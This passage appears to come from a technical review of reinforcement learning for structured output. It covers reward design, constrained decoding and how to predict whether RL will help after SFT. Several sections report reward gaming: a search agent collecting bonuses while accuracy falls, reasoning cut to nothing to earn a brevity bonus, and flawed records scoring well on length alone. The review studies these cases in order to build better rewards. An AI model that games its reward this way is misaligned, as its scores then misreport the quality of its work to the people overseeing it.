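A pass-or-fail check gives the same score to an object with one stray comma and to a page of chat. If every output in a group fails, GRPO has no signal for which came closest. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded validator instead. It scores an object by the share of its tokens that are correct, so an object with 10 out of 100 tokens breaking the schema scores 0.9. When the text doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error, pads it and checks the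 remaining content.

One weakness of a ratio like this is that padding raises it. The same 10 bad tokens in a 200-token object would score 0.95.

Lu and colleagues collected about 40,000 JSON schemas from public sources and set three kinds of task. In the first, the model must write any object that fits a complex schema. In the second, it must also obey a rule written in a field's description, such as encoding given words in base64. In the third, it must insert a string full of special characters and escape them correctly. The table shows the overall percentage of outputs that passed.

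| Starting model | No training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |

RL is an alternative to SFT in this experiment, so the results don't show what RL would add after SFT. The experiment also uses a version of PPO that combines the validator's score with a learned reward model's score.

SFT was also at a disadvantage, because Lu and colleagues couldn't obtain enough valid objects for the complex schemas. They tried automatic generators and prompting other models, but neither worked at scale. This is a good reason to use RL, because a program can check an object against a schema even when nobody has a correct example for the model to imitate.

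The graded validator helped modestly. In short runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the score from 28.5% to 31.2%, and the graded validator raised it to 35.6%. Keeping the pass-or-fail reward but letting the model write its reasoning as comments inside the JSON raised it to 44.9%. Compared with the pass-or-fail reward alone, the comments added about three times as many points as the partial credit.

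Training improved the structure of the 8-billion-parameter model's output but not its reasoning. When the model answered GSM8K problems inside a schema, its score fell from 95.9% before training to 89.5% after SFT and 90.9% after RL.

Whether RL outperformed SFT on tool calls depended on the model's size. On live tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the larger model scored 70.1% with RL and 52.7% with SFT, and the biggest difference was in recognising requests that no available tool could serve. The smaller model scored 57.0% with RL and 64.1% with SFT, although the paper describes this result as a success. Because the SFT data included thousands of tool calls, RL's lower score on the smaller model is less surprising, and its higher score on the larger model is more impressive.

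Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, give partial credit for content. Their model turns manufacturing documents into JSON records. If the answer parses, its reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching fields}}{\text{fields in either object}} + \frac{\min(\ell_a, \ell_g)}{\max(\ell_a, \ell_g)}\right)$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_g$ are the lengths of the answer and the reference. If the answer doesn't parse, or lacks its tags, the reward is 0. A separate check gives 1 point for using the reasoning and answer tags correctly.

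Only valid records earn this reward, but half of the reward depends only on length. The film-directors record has two top-level fields, the list of directors and the true-or-false answer. In the valid but flawed record, neither field matches the reference, because one wrong nationality makes the whole list differ and the true-or-false answer is also wrong. The reward is still 0.5 because the lengths are about equal. Nonsense values of the right length would also earn 0.5. For nested records, comparing individual values would give a more useful signal.

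Agarwal and colleagues reversed the usual order of training, applying GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on 20,000 examples and then SFT on 10,000. The final model got 62.4% of fields right on average, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

The trained model beat much larger models, but those had no training on this synthetic dataset, and there is no comparison with SFT alone. SFT was the last training stage and could account for most of the result. An SFT-only baseline would have needed little compute, since SFT took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 20 hours on eight for GRPO.

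### Habits that the reward leaves out

Raj and colleagues found that RL can undo what SFT taught the Indian-language model. Their SFT model usually answered questions in the requested language, but none of the four RL environments rewarded it for doing so. They tested the model on XQuAD-Indic, in which the answer to each question is a short span of a passage in an Indian language. After 40 steps of RL, the share of answers in English had risen from 8.7% to 91.7%, and F1 had fallen from 36.5 to 17.2.

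Among answers in the right script, F1 rose from 37.7 to 61.2, so the model may still have understood the passages. But only 5.4% of the answers after RL were in the right script, and those could have been the easy cases.

The reward had no language term, but English outputs still earned 0.17 more on average, almost entirely in the environments for JSON and tool use. If English outputs tend to score higher for any reason, RL makes English more common. RL could also change the conventions of a JSON record, such as writing `null` for a value that the document doesn't contain. If guessing sometimes earns a content point and `null` never does, the model will learn to guess.

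Raj and colleagues tested a fix in a second run from the same SFT model. They added a reward for the share of answer words in the requested script, a penalty for repetition and a set of Indian-language tasks. F1 on XQuAD-Indic reached 50.4, above the SFT model's score. Because they changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the language reward alone.

When the repair rewarded only Indian scripts, the model learned to answer English prompts in them too, so the team kept English prompts as about 10% of the data.

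In the second run, the model lost a different habit, making two tool calls in one message. Its score on a test of this fell from 69.5% before RL to 0.5% afterwards. In 95 of the 96 cases the team examined, the model made the missing call on its next turn. The training environment had always replied after a single call, so the model had learned to make one call at a time. Its score on multi-turn tasks rose from 34% to 58%.

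That run also set a minimum of 0.05 on the standard deviation used to normalise the advantages, which other developers could copy. In the earlier example of seven queries scoring 0.50 and one scoring 0.51, this floor would cut the largest advantage from 2.65 to about 0.18, so trivial differences in partial credit would have little effect.

A practical precaution before RL is to list every model behavior that the receiving program relies on. Each needs a term in the reward or a separate measurement at every checkpoint. In addition to accuracy, Raj and colleagues recommend tracking the number of tool calls and the rates of correct script, boxed answers and successful parsing.

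### A steady score while accuracy falls

An additive reward can also hide a decline in the content it's supposed to improve. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching for documents. Its reward was the answer's F1 score plus a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, minus penalties for extra searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

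By step 1,000, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen to 19.9%, from an average of 26.8% at step 500, even though the training score looked healthy at about 0.50. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was too low and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma's explanation is that each part of the reward was awarded independently, so the model could get the bonus without a right answer. The book says the model learned to search a lot, but the book's figures show about one search per question at step 1,000. A simpler reading is that the model searched once and reused the wording of whatever it found. This would get the bonus and avoid the penalties, even on questions that need a second search.

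The 6.9-point fall in accuracy may be measurement error, since Verma reports two evaluations of a later checkpoint, with 500 questions per dataset, that differ by 7.7 points. Measurement error is less likely to explain the two collapses.

Verma's remedy is to make the additional terms count only when the answer is at least partly right:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times (\text{bonus} - \text{penalties})$$

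Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as $F_1$ goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is therefore 0 for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer can no longer earn the bonus. The multiplier is 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

According to Verma, a run without this gate did not collapse but did worse. A run with only the F1 reward, without any of the additional terms, began to make pointless tool calls and collapsed by about step 600. The tests of individual terms are incomplete because the run without the bonus ran out of memory and Verma paused the one without the search penalty.

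Verma points out that if nearly every answer scores zero, the gate keeps the additional terms from ever taking effect. The gate also cancels the penalties for wrong answers, including the penalty for malformed calls. A reward for structured output should therefore keep the parsing check outside such a gate. Otherwise, an answer with wrong content gets the same reward whether or not its JSON is valid.

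Length rewards can mislead in a similar way. In another of Raj and colleagues' experiments, a second language model judged the answers without seeing the reasoning, and the reward included a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores rose. Setting a target length instead still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The team eventually penalised only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

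### What RL adds to constrained decoding

Much of what these rewards teach is correct formatting, which constrained decoding also provides. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a model opens with a brace 60% of the time and with a line of chat otherwise, which counts as a failure. If 70% of the records that open with a brace are right, its accuracy is 42%. Blocking the chat raises accuracy to 70%, because every response then opens with a brace.

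Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general result. If $P(y)$ is the probability that the model writes output $y$, and the grammar allows $y$, then under the constraint the probability becomes

$$P_C(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at step $t$. No $Z_t$ can exceed 1, so no allowed output becomes less likely. With the same prompt and the same strict grading, constrained decoding therefore can't reduce expected accuracy, as long as the grammar allows the right answers. In the team's experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters, it matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The gains were largest when the constraint included knowledge about the answer, such as its exact number of letters.

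Other measurements from 2026 seem to contradict this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Enforcement can also hurt large models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), it cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%, although accuracy recovered to 100% after rounds of repair. Another model in the same study went from 0% to 75%.

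The most puzzling case is a calendar task in *The Constraint Tax*, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 requests into tool calls. Every call was valid, whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the schema was enforced. But 91.5% of the calls were right with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0% with the schema enforced. Nearly all the errors with the schema enforced were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

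Enforcing the grammar would have changed nothing if it had allowed everything the model was already writing. So either the two set-ups differed in some other way, or the grammar blocked outputs that the schema check accepts. A mismatch like that can easily happen, because JSON Schema ignores the order of an object's keys, while a grammar may require a particular order. A developer who sees a large loss can check for this by comparing the grammar with the model's own valid outputs before blaming constrained decoding in general.

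A grammar probably also lowers accuracy when it applies from the first token and has no field for reasoning, because the model then has to answer immediately. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) lets the model write an unconstrained draft first, then applies the grammar to a second output based on that draft. On GSM8K with a strict JSON format, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%, and of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 73.9%. The draft takes extra generation but no training.

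Speed is a weaker argument for RL than it used to be. Hu and Wu measured 15.2 tokens per second with the constrained decoder Outlines and 90.6 with their RL model. On the calendar task, however, a request took 1.69 seconds with the schema enforced and 1.63 without it. The slowdown from constrained decoding appears to depend heavily on the software and the schema. Nguyen and colleagues note that it grows with the complexity of the constraint, and that letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer can limit it.

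Hu and Wu's recipe experiment provides the most direct evidence of how much of RL's gain would remain if constrained decoding handled the format. With constrained decoding, Qwen3-4B reached 100% validity and 99.8% structural accuracy, compared with 92.1% and 89.7% with RL. Its content score was 79.5%, compared with 84.5% with RL. RL's large gain in form would therefore be unnecessary, and its remaining advantage would be about 5 points on the content score, which is partly based on the same word overlap as the reward.

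RL probably helps more when the rules are about meaning. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, RL beat SFT by 15.9 points on complex schemas, whose requirements a grammar could largely enforce. The gap was 32.0 points on rules written in ordinary language inside the schema, which a grammar built from the schema's formal part would not enforce.

None of these studies applies constrained decoding to both the SFT model and the model after RL. That comparison would show directly how much RL improves the content, and it needs no further training once both models exist. A developer can run the first half before RL by letting the SFT model reason first and then enforcing the grammar on its answer. If the remaining errors are mostly wrong values, the reward needs a good content check, and adding more reward for correct format won't help.

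## Sampling the SFT model to predict whether RL will help

Sampling a few thousand outputs from the SFT model takes little compute and gives a forecast of what RL can add. RL can make correct outputs more frequent on prompts the model gets right in only some attempts. If the model gets a prompt wrong in every attempt, RL may have nothing to reinforce, although researchers disagree about how firm that limit is.

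### The test, with an example

The test uses prompts held back from SFT. For each prompt, the developer samples several outputs with the instructions, length limit and temperature (how random the sampling is) planned for RL. The verifier marks each output right or wrong, and the developer sorts the prompts into those the model always got right, sometimes got right and never got right.

Suppose there are 200 prompts with eight outputs each.

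| Result over eight outputs | Prompts | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90 | 720 of 720 |
| Mixed (half right) | 50 | 200 of 400 |
| Always wrong | 60 | 0 of 480 |
| Total | 200 | 920 of 1,600 |

Accuracy is 920/1,600, or 57.5%. The model was right at least once on 140 of the 200 prompts, so pass@8 is 70%. If RL made every output right on the 50 mixed prompts and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to 70%. RL can therefore add at most 12.5 points by making the model consistent on prompts it sometimes gets right. The remaining 30 points would have to come from the 60 prompts it never got right.

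Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this. Another model with the same 57.5% accuracy could fail all eight attempts on only 10 prompts. Its pass@8 would be 95%, and answering the other prompts more reliably could raise its accuracy by as much as 37.5 points.

The 50 mixed prompts also supply most of the learning signal when RL starts. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, a new group of eight samples has a 99% chance of being mixed, while most groups from the other 150 prompts would have equal rewards.

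The calculation starts from the accuracy of random samples. Many deployed systems instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and may already be more accurate. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems. Before training, the model got 42.5% of its random samples right but scored 67.3% with greedy decoding. GRPO on prompts of mixed difficulty raised the sampled figure by 34.6 points and the greedy figure by only 11.5. A developer who plans to deploy with greedy decoding should therefore compare pass@8 with the greedy score.

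Some of the 12.5 points may also be achievable without RL. If the verifier needs no reference answer, as with a schema check or Lean's compiler, the deployed system can sample several outputs and return one that passes. This requires generating more text per request but no training, and it improves only what the verifier can check.

### Prompts the model always gets wrong

Eight failures are weak evidence about a single prompt. If the model's true success rate on a prompt is 5%, it will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time. Drawing 64 more outputs for each of the 60 prompts the model always got wrong would take 3,840 outputs, and would produce at least one success on about 96% of prompts with a 5% success rate.

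Sometimes problems look hard because the grader rejects correct answers. Chaudhry's original grader accepted only an exact answer line and rejected the same line in bold type. In one large sampling run, it marked 3,326 right answers as wrong. Of the 2,843 problems it labelled as hard, the model had answered 678 (24%) correctly in a format the grader rejected. RL with that grader would have rewarded a change in formatting, which would have looked like progress on hard problems.

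Limits on the output can have the same effect. When Verma raised a search agent's turn limit to four, its accuracy rose by about 15 points, because the old limit had been cutting it off on questions that need several searches. Verma made the change in a resumed training run, so further training may have contributed. Still, changing a limit takes little work, so it makes sense to try it before RL.

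If the grader and the limits are sound, reading the failed outputs helps. When the model makes a different mistake each time, more samples may well include a correct answer. RL has no better answer to reinforce if every sample contains the same mistake, as in the fault-diagnosis experiment of *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Best of eight against GRPO in object detection

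In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with the best of eight samples from the SFT model. Their model, Rex-Omni, finds objects in an image and writes them as structured text, with a name followed by four coordinate tokens for each box. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct by SFT on 22 million examples, then applied GRPO with rewards based on the geometry of the boxes.

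For each image, they drew eight outputs from the SFT model and kept the one that scored highest against the reference. This is the equivalent of pass@8 for a task with partial credit. The table gives F1 scores, where a predicted box counts as a match if its overlap with a reference box is at least half the area of their union.

| Dataset | SFT | Best of eight SFT samples | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
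| COCO | 68.2 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| LVIS | 60.3 | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Dense200 | 60.2 | 50.6 | 78.4 |

On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, GRPO gained 3.8 points and ended just below the best of eight, as one would expect if RL only made good outputs more frequent. On LVIS, which has many rare kinds of object, and Dense200, which has crowded images, GRPO scored far above the best of eight. Jiang and colleagues conclude that GRPO improves consistency on simple datasets and the predictions themselves on complex ones.

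The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. On LVIS and Dense200, the best of eight samples scored lower than one ordinary output from the same SFT model, so the best-of-eight score can't be the model's upper limit. The likely cause is the sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Rex-Omni writes about 87 boxes for an average Dense200 image, so each sample has hundreds of chances for an error. A fairer test would use a lower temperature and include the ordinary output among the candidates. If random samples are much worse than a model's normal outputs, pass@k will underestimate what the model can do.

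Other results from the same experiments suggest that GRPO mainly removed two recognisable errors. One was that the SFT model sometimes repeated the same box many times. On VisDrone, another dataset with crowded images, GRPO scored 61.6 and SFT scored 55.6. This gap disappeared when Jiang and colleagues filtered out the repeated boxes, with GRPO scoring 62.1 and SFT 62.3.

On Dense200, the SFT model often drew a single box around nearly the entire image. Excluding the images where this happened reduced GRPO's lead from 19.3 points to 7.2. When both models found every object, their boxes were about equally precise.

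Both checks make the SFT model look somewhat better than it is. The filter for repeated boxes uses the true number of objects, which a deployed system wouldn't know, and the Dense200 check drops failed images instead of correcting them. But a simple program could detect ten identical boxes in a row without a reference answer. If the always-wrong prompts share an error like this, fixing it in code is worth trying before training the model to avoid it.

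### How much of the available gain GRPO collects

Sampling the SFT model shows how often it already produces right answers, but the training method determines how many of those answers it learns to produce reliably. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (SFT on accepted outputs) on counting problems, in which the model filters and transforms a given range of integers and returns one number, such as the median of what remains.

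Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO used the same three sets of training prompts: 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. On the 100-prompt sets, each method had the same budget of 19,200 sampled outputs. Chaudhry tried 27 configurations of rejection-sampling fine-tuning but only one recipe for GRPO, so the tuning favoured rejection sampling, the simpler method.

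The table gives the range of average scores across the three training sets, with three seeds for each. The last row shows a single run that rewarded the model for completing a clearly marked answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

| Training | Sampled accuracy (%) | Greedy accuracy (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 67.3 | 80.3 | 98.0 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 51.2–54.4 | 65.9–69.6 | 83.0–84.9 | 94.0–96.3 |
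| GRPO | 70.1–77.1 | 74.3–78.8 | 87.4–92.7 | 95.7–96.7 |
| GRPO, format reward only | 60.3 | 63.7 | 82.7 | 94.0 |

GRPO greatly increased the chance that a single sample was right, but pass@64 did not rise. Before GRPO, the model could already solve 98 of the 100 problems used for the pass@k scores within 64 attempts, and GRPO made those correct solutions more frequent.

Pass@8 rose by up to 12.4 points, so GRPO could improve the model on some problems that it would usually have failed eight times in a row. In the 200-prompt example, the 12.5-point limit applies only to prompts with a success among the first eight outputs, and sampling more outputs per prompt would probably raise it.

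Much of the gain in sampled accuracy may come from learning the format. The format-only reward added 17.8 points, about half of GRPO's largest gain and more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning added. Unlike GRPO with the correctness reward, however, it didn't improve greedy accuracy. The starting model hadn't been through SFT, so it probably had more to learn about format than a typical SFT model.

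Rejection-sampling fine-tuning may have done worse because most of its training data came from easy problems. It kept every correct output, and the model produces far more of those on easy prompts. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 accepted outputs came from hard prompts. On the hard third of the test, rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, at best about the same as the 29.0% before training, while GRPO scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. Capping the number of accepted outputs per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

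The samples also came from the untrained model and never changed. When Chaudhry ran three rounds on the 73 selected prompts, drawing new samples from the improved model each time, greedy accuracy rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's earlier 10.9-point lead there. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on accepted outputs comes close to GRPO when it draws new samples at every iteration, but these experiments didn't test sampling that often.

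Another difference is that GRPO also learns from wrong outputs. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what this does to any one feature of an output. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ outputs in a group are right, and that the feature appears in $k_+$ of the right outputs and $k_-$ of the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping, length and the KL penalty, GRPO's push on the feature is proportional to

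$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G-n}\right)$$

Suppose four of the eight database queries in a group are right, and an unnecessary join appears in two of the right queries and three of the wrong ones. The bracket is the join's rate among the right queries minus its rate among the wrong ones, 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the join less common. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all four right queries, including the two with the join.

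Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this in a small model that simplifies strings of letters with rewriting rules. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and it accumulated many invalid steps that had appeared in successful outputs. GRPO kept invalid steps rare and continued to improve.

In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO scored 77.8% when trained only on the 73 prompts that the test marked as mixed and 78.8% when trained on all 100, a difference well within the noise. Removing the other prompts in advance therefore mainly reduces the number of samples that have to be generated. In the full mixed set, the share of groups with equal rewards grew from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end, so a selection made before training goes out of date quickly.

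### Can RL teach what the model never gets right?

In the 200-prompt example, exceeding the 12.5-point limit would require progress on the 60 always-wrong prompts. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that RL can't create a solution that the earlier model had no chance of writing. They consider an idealised objective, the average 0/1 reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model before RL. If that model answers a prompt correctly with probability $q$, the best possible model under this objective does so with probability

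$$\frac{qa}{(1-q)+qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

When $q$ is 0, the result is also 0. Ni and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, and GRPO improved performance on unfamiliar tasks only when those tasks overlapped with the pretraining data.

The formula puts only a weak limit on RL. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in the original GRPO experiments, $a$ is about 72 billion, so a success rate of one in a billion could rise to nearly 99%. Language models rarely give any sequence a probability of exactly zero, and many current recipes have no KL penalty. The practical limit is whether the model ever produces a success during training.

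*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes RL needs to work. The researchers trained small models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works, so the model should switch tools after two or three failures. They controlled how often the pretraining data showed this switch, then applied GRPO.

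When the switch was rare, nearly every run learned it for all nine test rules or for none. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups containing at least one success with the new action:

$$\sum_{\text{groups}} \left(1-(1-p)^G\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance, before training, that one attempt makes the switch and wins. Runs had a 10% chance of learning the skill at about 10 expected groups, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch with the usual budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times that budget.

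This turns the sampling test into a rough estimate of the training needed. Suppose a dataset has 60 hard prompts, and the model gets each one right once in 1,000 attempts. One pass with groups of eight would produce an average of about 0.5 groups with a correct output. If the success rate stayed the same, 20 passes would produce about 10 such groups, and 73 passes about 35. Measuring a rate this low would take several thousand outputs.

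The threshold of 35 won't transfer directly. Even in the puzzle world, where the largest model had only 85 million parameters, it shifted with the learning rate, the optimiser and the model size. All the successes in the puzzle world also taught the same skill. In one run, the model never tried the right tool for one rule during RL, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch elsewhere. Correcting wrong JSON records may likewise take a shared skill, such as converting dates, or each record may need a different fact.

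Released models show little sign of new ability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by RL with the models they started from, on mathematics and physics problems. The starting models already reasoned at length, and Yang drew eight answers per problem from each model. The analysis divides each change in accuracy into three parts:

- *finishing*, or completing an answer before the token limit
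- *reliability*, or being right more often once finished
- *reach*, or solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the reverse

Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only 3.5% of these held up when Yang resampled the answers or read them.

For 16 of the models, the starting model usually finished within the training token limit, and RL improved physics accuracy mainly through reliability, which added 3.2 points on average. For the other four, the starting model often ran out of tokens, and finishing more often added 7.8 points while reliability added 0.2. In structured output with long reasoning, a record cut off before its closing brace counts as invalid, so RL could appear to teach the format when it only shortens the reasoning.

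Controlled experiments have found larger gains from RL on problems just beyond what the model can do reliably. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. The model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was also correct.

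On the familiar problems, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On both harder sets, RL training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend training on prompts the model fails in one attempt but solves in several, and reselecting them as the model improves.

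They also varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in an unfamiliar context. At 1%, RL extended the model's skills to that context, even for problems with 20 operations, but at 0.1% or none it did not. If SFT examples work similarly, adding a few examples of a rare construction, such as a nested query, could move some prompts out of the always-wrong category before RL, though no experiment here tests that.

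Abdulsalam and colleagues studied the case closest to SFT followed by RL on structured output. They used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, writing each step in a fixed format. The output limit was 128 tokens. The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose solutions fit within the limit, but rarely solved circuits whose solutions were one to four steps too long, even in 1,024 attempts.

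GRPO then rewarded only the final answer. With 16 attempts per circuit, the new model solved 27 of 40 circuits that were one step too long, 20 of 40 that were two steps too long, 6 of 40 that were three steps too long and 4 of 40 that were four steps too long. In each success, the model combined several steps into one, which the SFT examples had never shown. For example, it reduced "A xor (B xor B)" directly to A instead of simplifying the bracket first. It also used a combination that the RL problems had never required, and correctly simplified 7 of the 9 circuits where that combination applied.

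This is good evidence that RL can assemble new procedures from steps the model already knows. It is weaker evidence that RL makes harder problems solvable, because the SFT model might have solved many of the circuits it failed on if the token limit had been higher. Yang would classify much of that gain as finishing. Even after RL, the model did not reduce "(X and Y) or X" to X, a standard simplification that works differently from the others, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped.

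Given these results, the 12.5-point figure is a reasonable first estimate, though RL can sometimes exceed it. RL is most likely to do so when the prompts the model always gets wrong require a longer or shorter combination of operations that it performs correctly elsewhere. If those prompts require a fact or rule the model doesn't know, adding it to the SFT data or the prompt is a better option.

### Mixed prompts that produced no gain

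Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (August 2026) compares structured generation tasks at controlled levels of difficulty and reports that headroom alone is not enough for RL to help after SFT. A small text-to-SQL experiment suggests that a good supply of mixed prompts may not be enough either. The resulting model, which its developer published on Hugging Face as *slmsql-grpo-v2*, did not beat its own SFT starting point.

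The developer first applied GRPO to training questions from Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark on which the SFT model already scored about 82%. In about 70% of the groups, every sample received the same reward, and accuracy didn't improve. For a second run, the developer sampled eight queries for each of 1,367 synthetic questions and kept the 494 questions for which two to six queries were correct. Among the questions left out, 502 had no correct queries and 184 had all eight correct.

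As intended, the filter reduced the share of groups with equal rewards to between 5% and 20%, and the model received a gradient at every step. But after 400 steps, accuracy had gone from 36.9% to 36.2% on questions from BIRD, a harder benchmark, and from 82.0% to 83.0% on Spider.

One run with a small evaluation can't support the developer's conclusion that rewarding only the result of a query adds almost nothing in text-to-SQL. The BIRD test had 149 questions and the Spider test 200, so a real gain of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The training questions were also synthetic, and the model may have improved on similar questions without improving on the two benchmarks.

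A simpler explanation may be the low learning rate, which was one-fiftieth of the rate in Chaudhry's GRPO runs. Both developers trained only a small set of added weights, a method that usually allows higher rates. The model's queries became slightly shorter but otherwise changed little, as expected if training had barely changed the weights.

Scoring the final model on the 494 training questions, and on new questions from the same source, would help separate these explanations. If accuracy hasn't risen even on the training questions, the problem is the optimisation or the reward. If it has risen there but not on the new questions, the model has memorised answers. If it has risen on both but not on the benchmarks, the RL prompts are too unlike the benchmark questions.

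## Measuring what RL adds in extraction, diagnosis and formatting

On many structured-output tasks, RL after SFT adds too little for a small test to detect. In studies of fault diagnosis, extraction, citation and Markdown formatting, the gains on data similar to the training data were mostly under one point. With gains this small, the choice of comparison can change the result more than RL does.

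### A fault-diagnosis experiment planned in advance

The most careful of these comparisons is *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which Amit Sagtani and Saloni Garg published in November 2026. Each of its tasks describes a training job that has gone wrong, with its settings, log excerpts and performance summaries. The model returns a JSON object with the fault codes, the quantities it had to calculate (such as the true batch size) and the corrected settings. A program recomputes the right values and gives partial credit for each part.

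Sagtani and Garg also checked that the tasks couldn't be solved by a trick. In an early version, a simple keyword search got a perfect score because the prompts leaked the answers. After they fixed the leak, the same search scored 0.296 out of 1.

The researchers had planned to compare SFT with RL alone. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one epoch of SFT on 1,200 correct answers raised the score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of GRPO without SFT raised it only from 0.311 to 0.314. They therefore changed the question to what GRPO adds after SFT. Before the full run, they wrote down the new design, including the models to compare, the two main tests and the wording of the conclusions. They would call a gain of less than about a point "modest but measurable" if its interval excluded zero, and reserve strong language for gains of at least five points.

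The full run used two epochs of SFT and 60 steps of GRPO, with 16 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt. The table shows the average scores.

| Test set | Starting model | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (200 tasks) | 0.309 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.325 |
| Shifted (241 tasks) | 0.340 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.370 |

The shifted tasks use wordings and fault variants absent from the training data. Sagtani and Garg had not tested any model on them before the full run.

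The two main tests covered only the tasks that involve calculation or interacting faults. On a 100-point scale, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points in the hard set (95% interval −0.06 to +0.51) and 0.33 points in the shifted set (+0.02 to +0.68).

Sagtani and Garg computed the intervals with a *paired bootstrap*. For each task, they subtracted the SFT model's score from the score after RL. They then drew a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and averaged the differences. They did this resampling 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the averages. Because both models answer the same tasks, a task that is hard for both doesn't widen the interval.

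The bootstrap interval measures uncertainty about the tasks but not about the training, because there was only one GRPO run. A second run with another random seed might not have gained 0.33 points. The interval's lower limit is only +0.02, and correcting for the two tests would probably push it below zero. The whole project cost $8.69 in computing, so a few more seeds would have been affordable.

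The study also compares the gain at each stage with the points still available. On the hard tasks, the starting model was 69.1 points short of a perfect score. SFT gained 51.9 of those points, and RL gained about 1% of the remaining 17.2. On the shifted tasks, SFT left 14.5 points, and RL gained about 2% of them. Comparing only the final model with the starting model would show a gain of 51.8 points on the shifted tasks, though nearly all of it came from SFT.

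### Why GRPO improved so little

Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that the SFT model made the same mistakes every time. When they sampled three answers per task, 95 (59%) of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model hadn't fully solved got the same score on all three. Groups of answers with identical scores would give GRPO no signal. There are several reasons to doubt that this explains most of the result.

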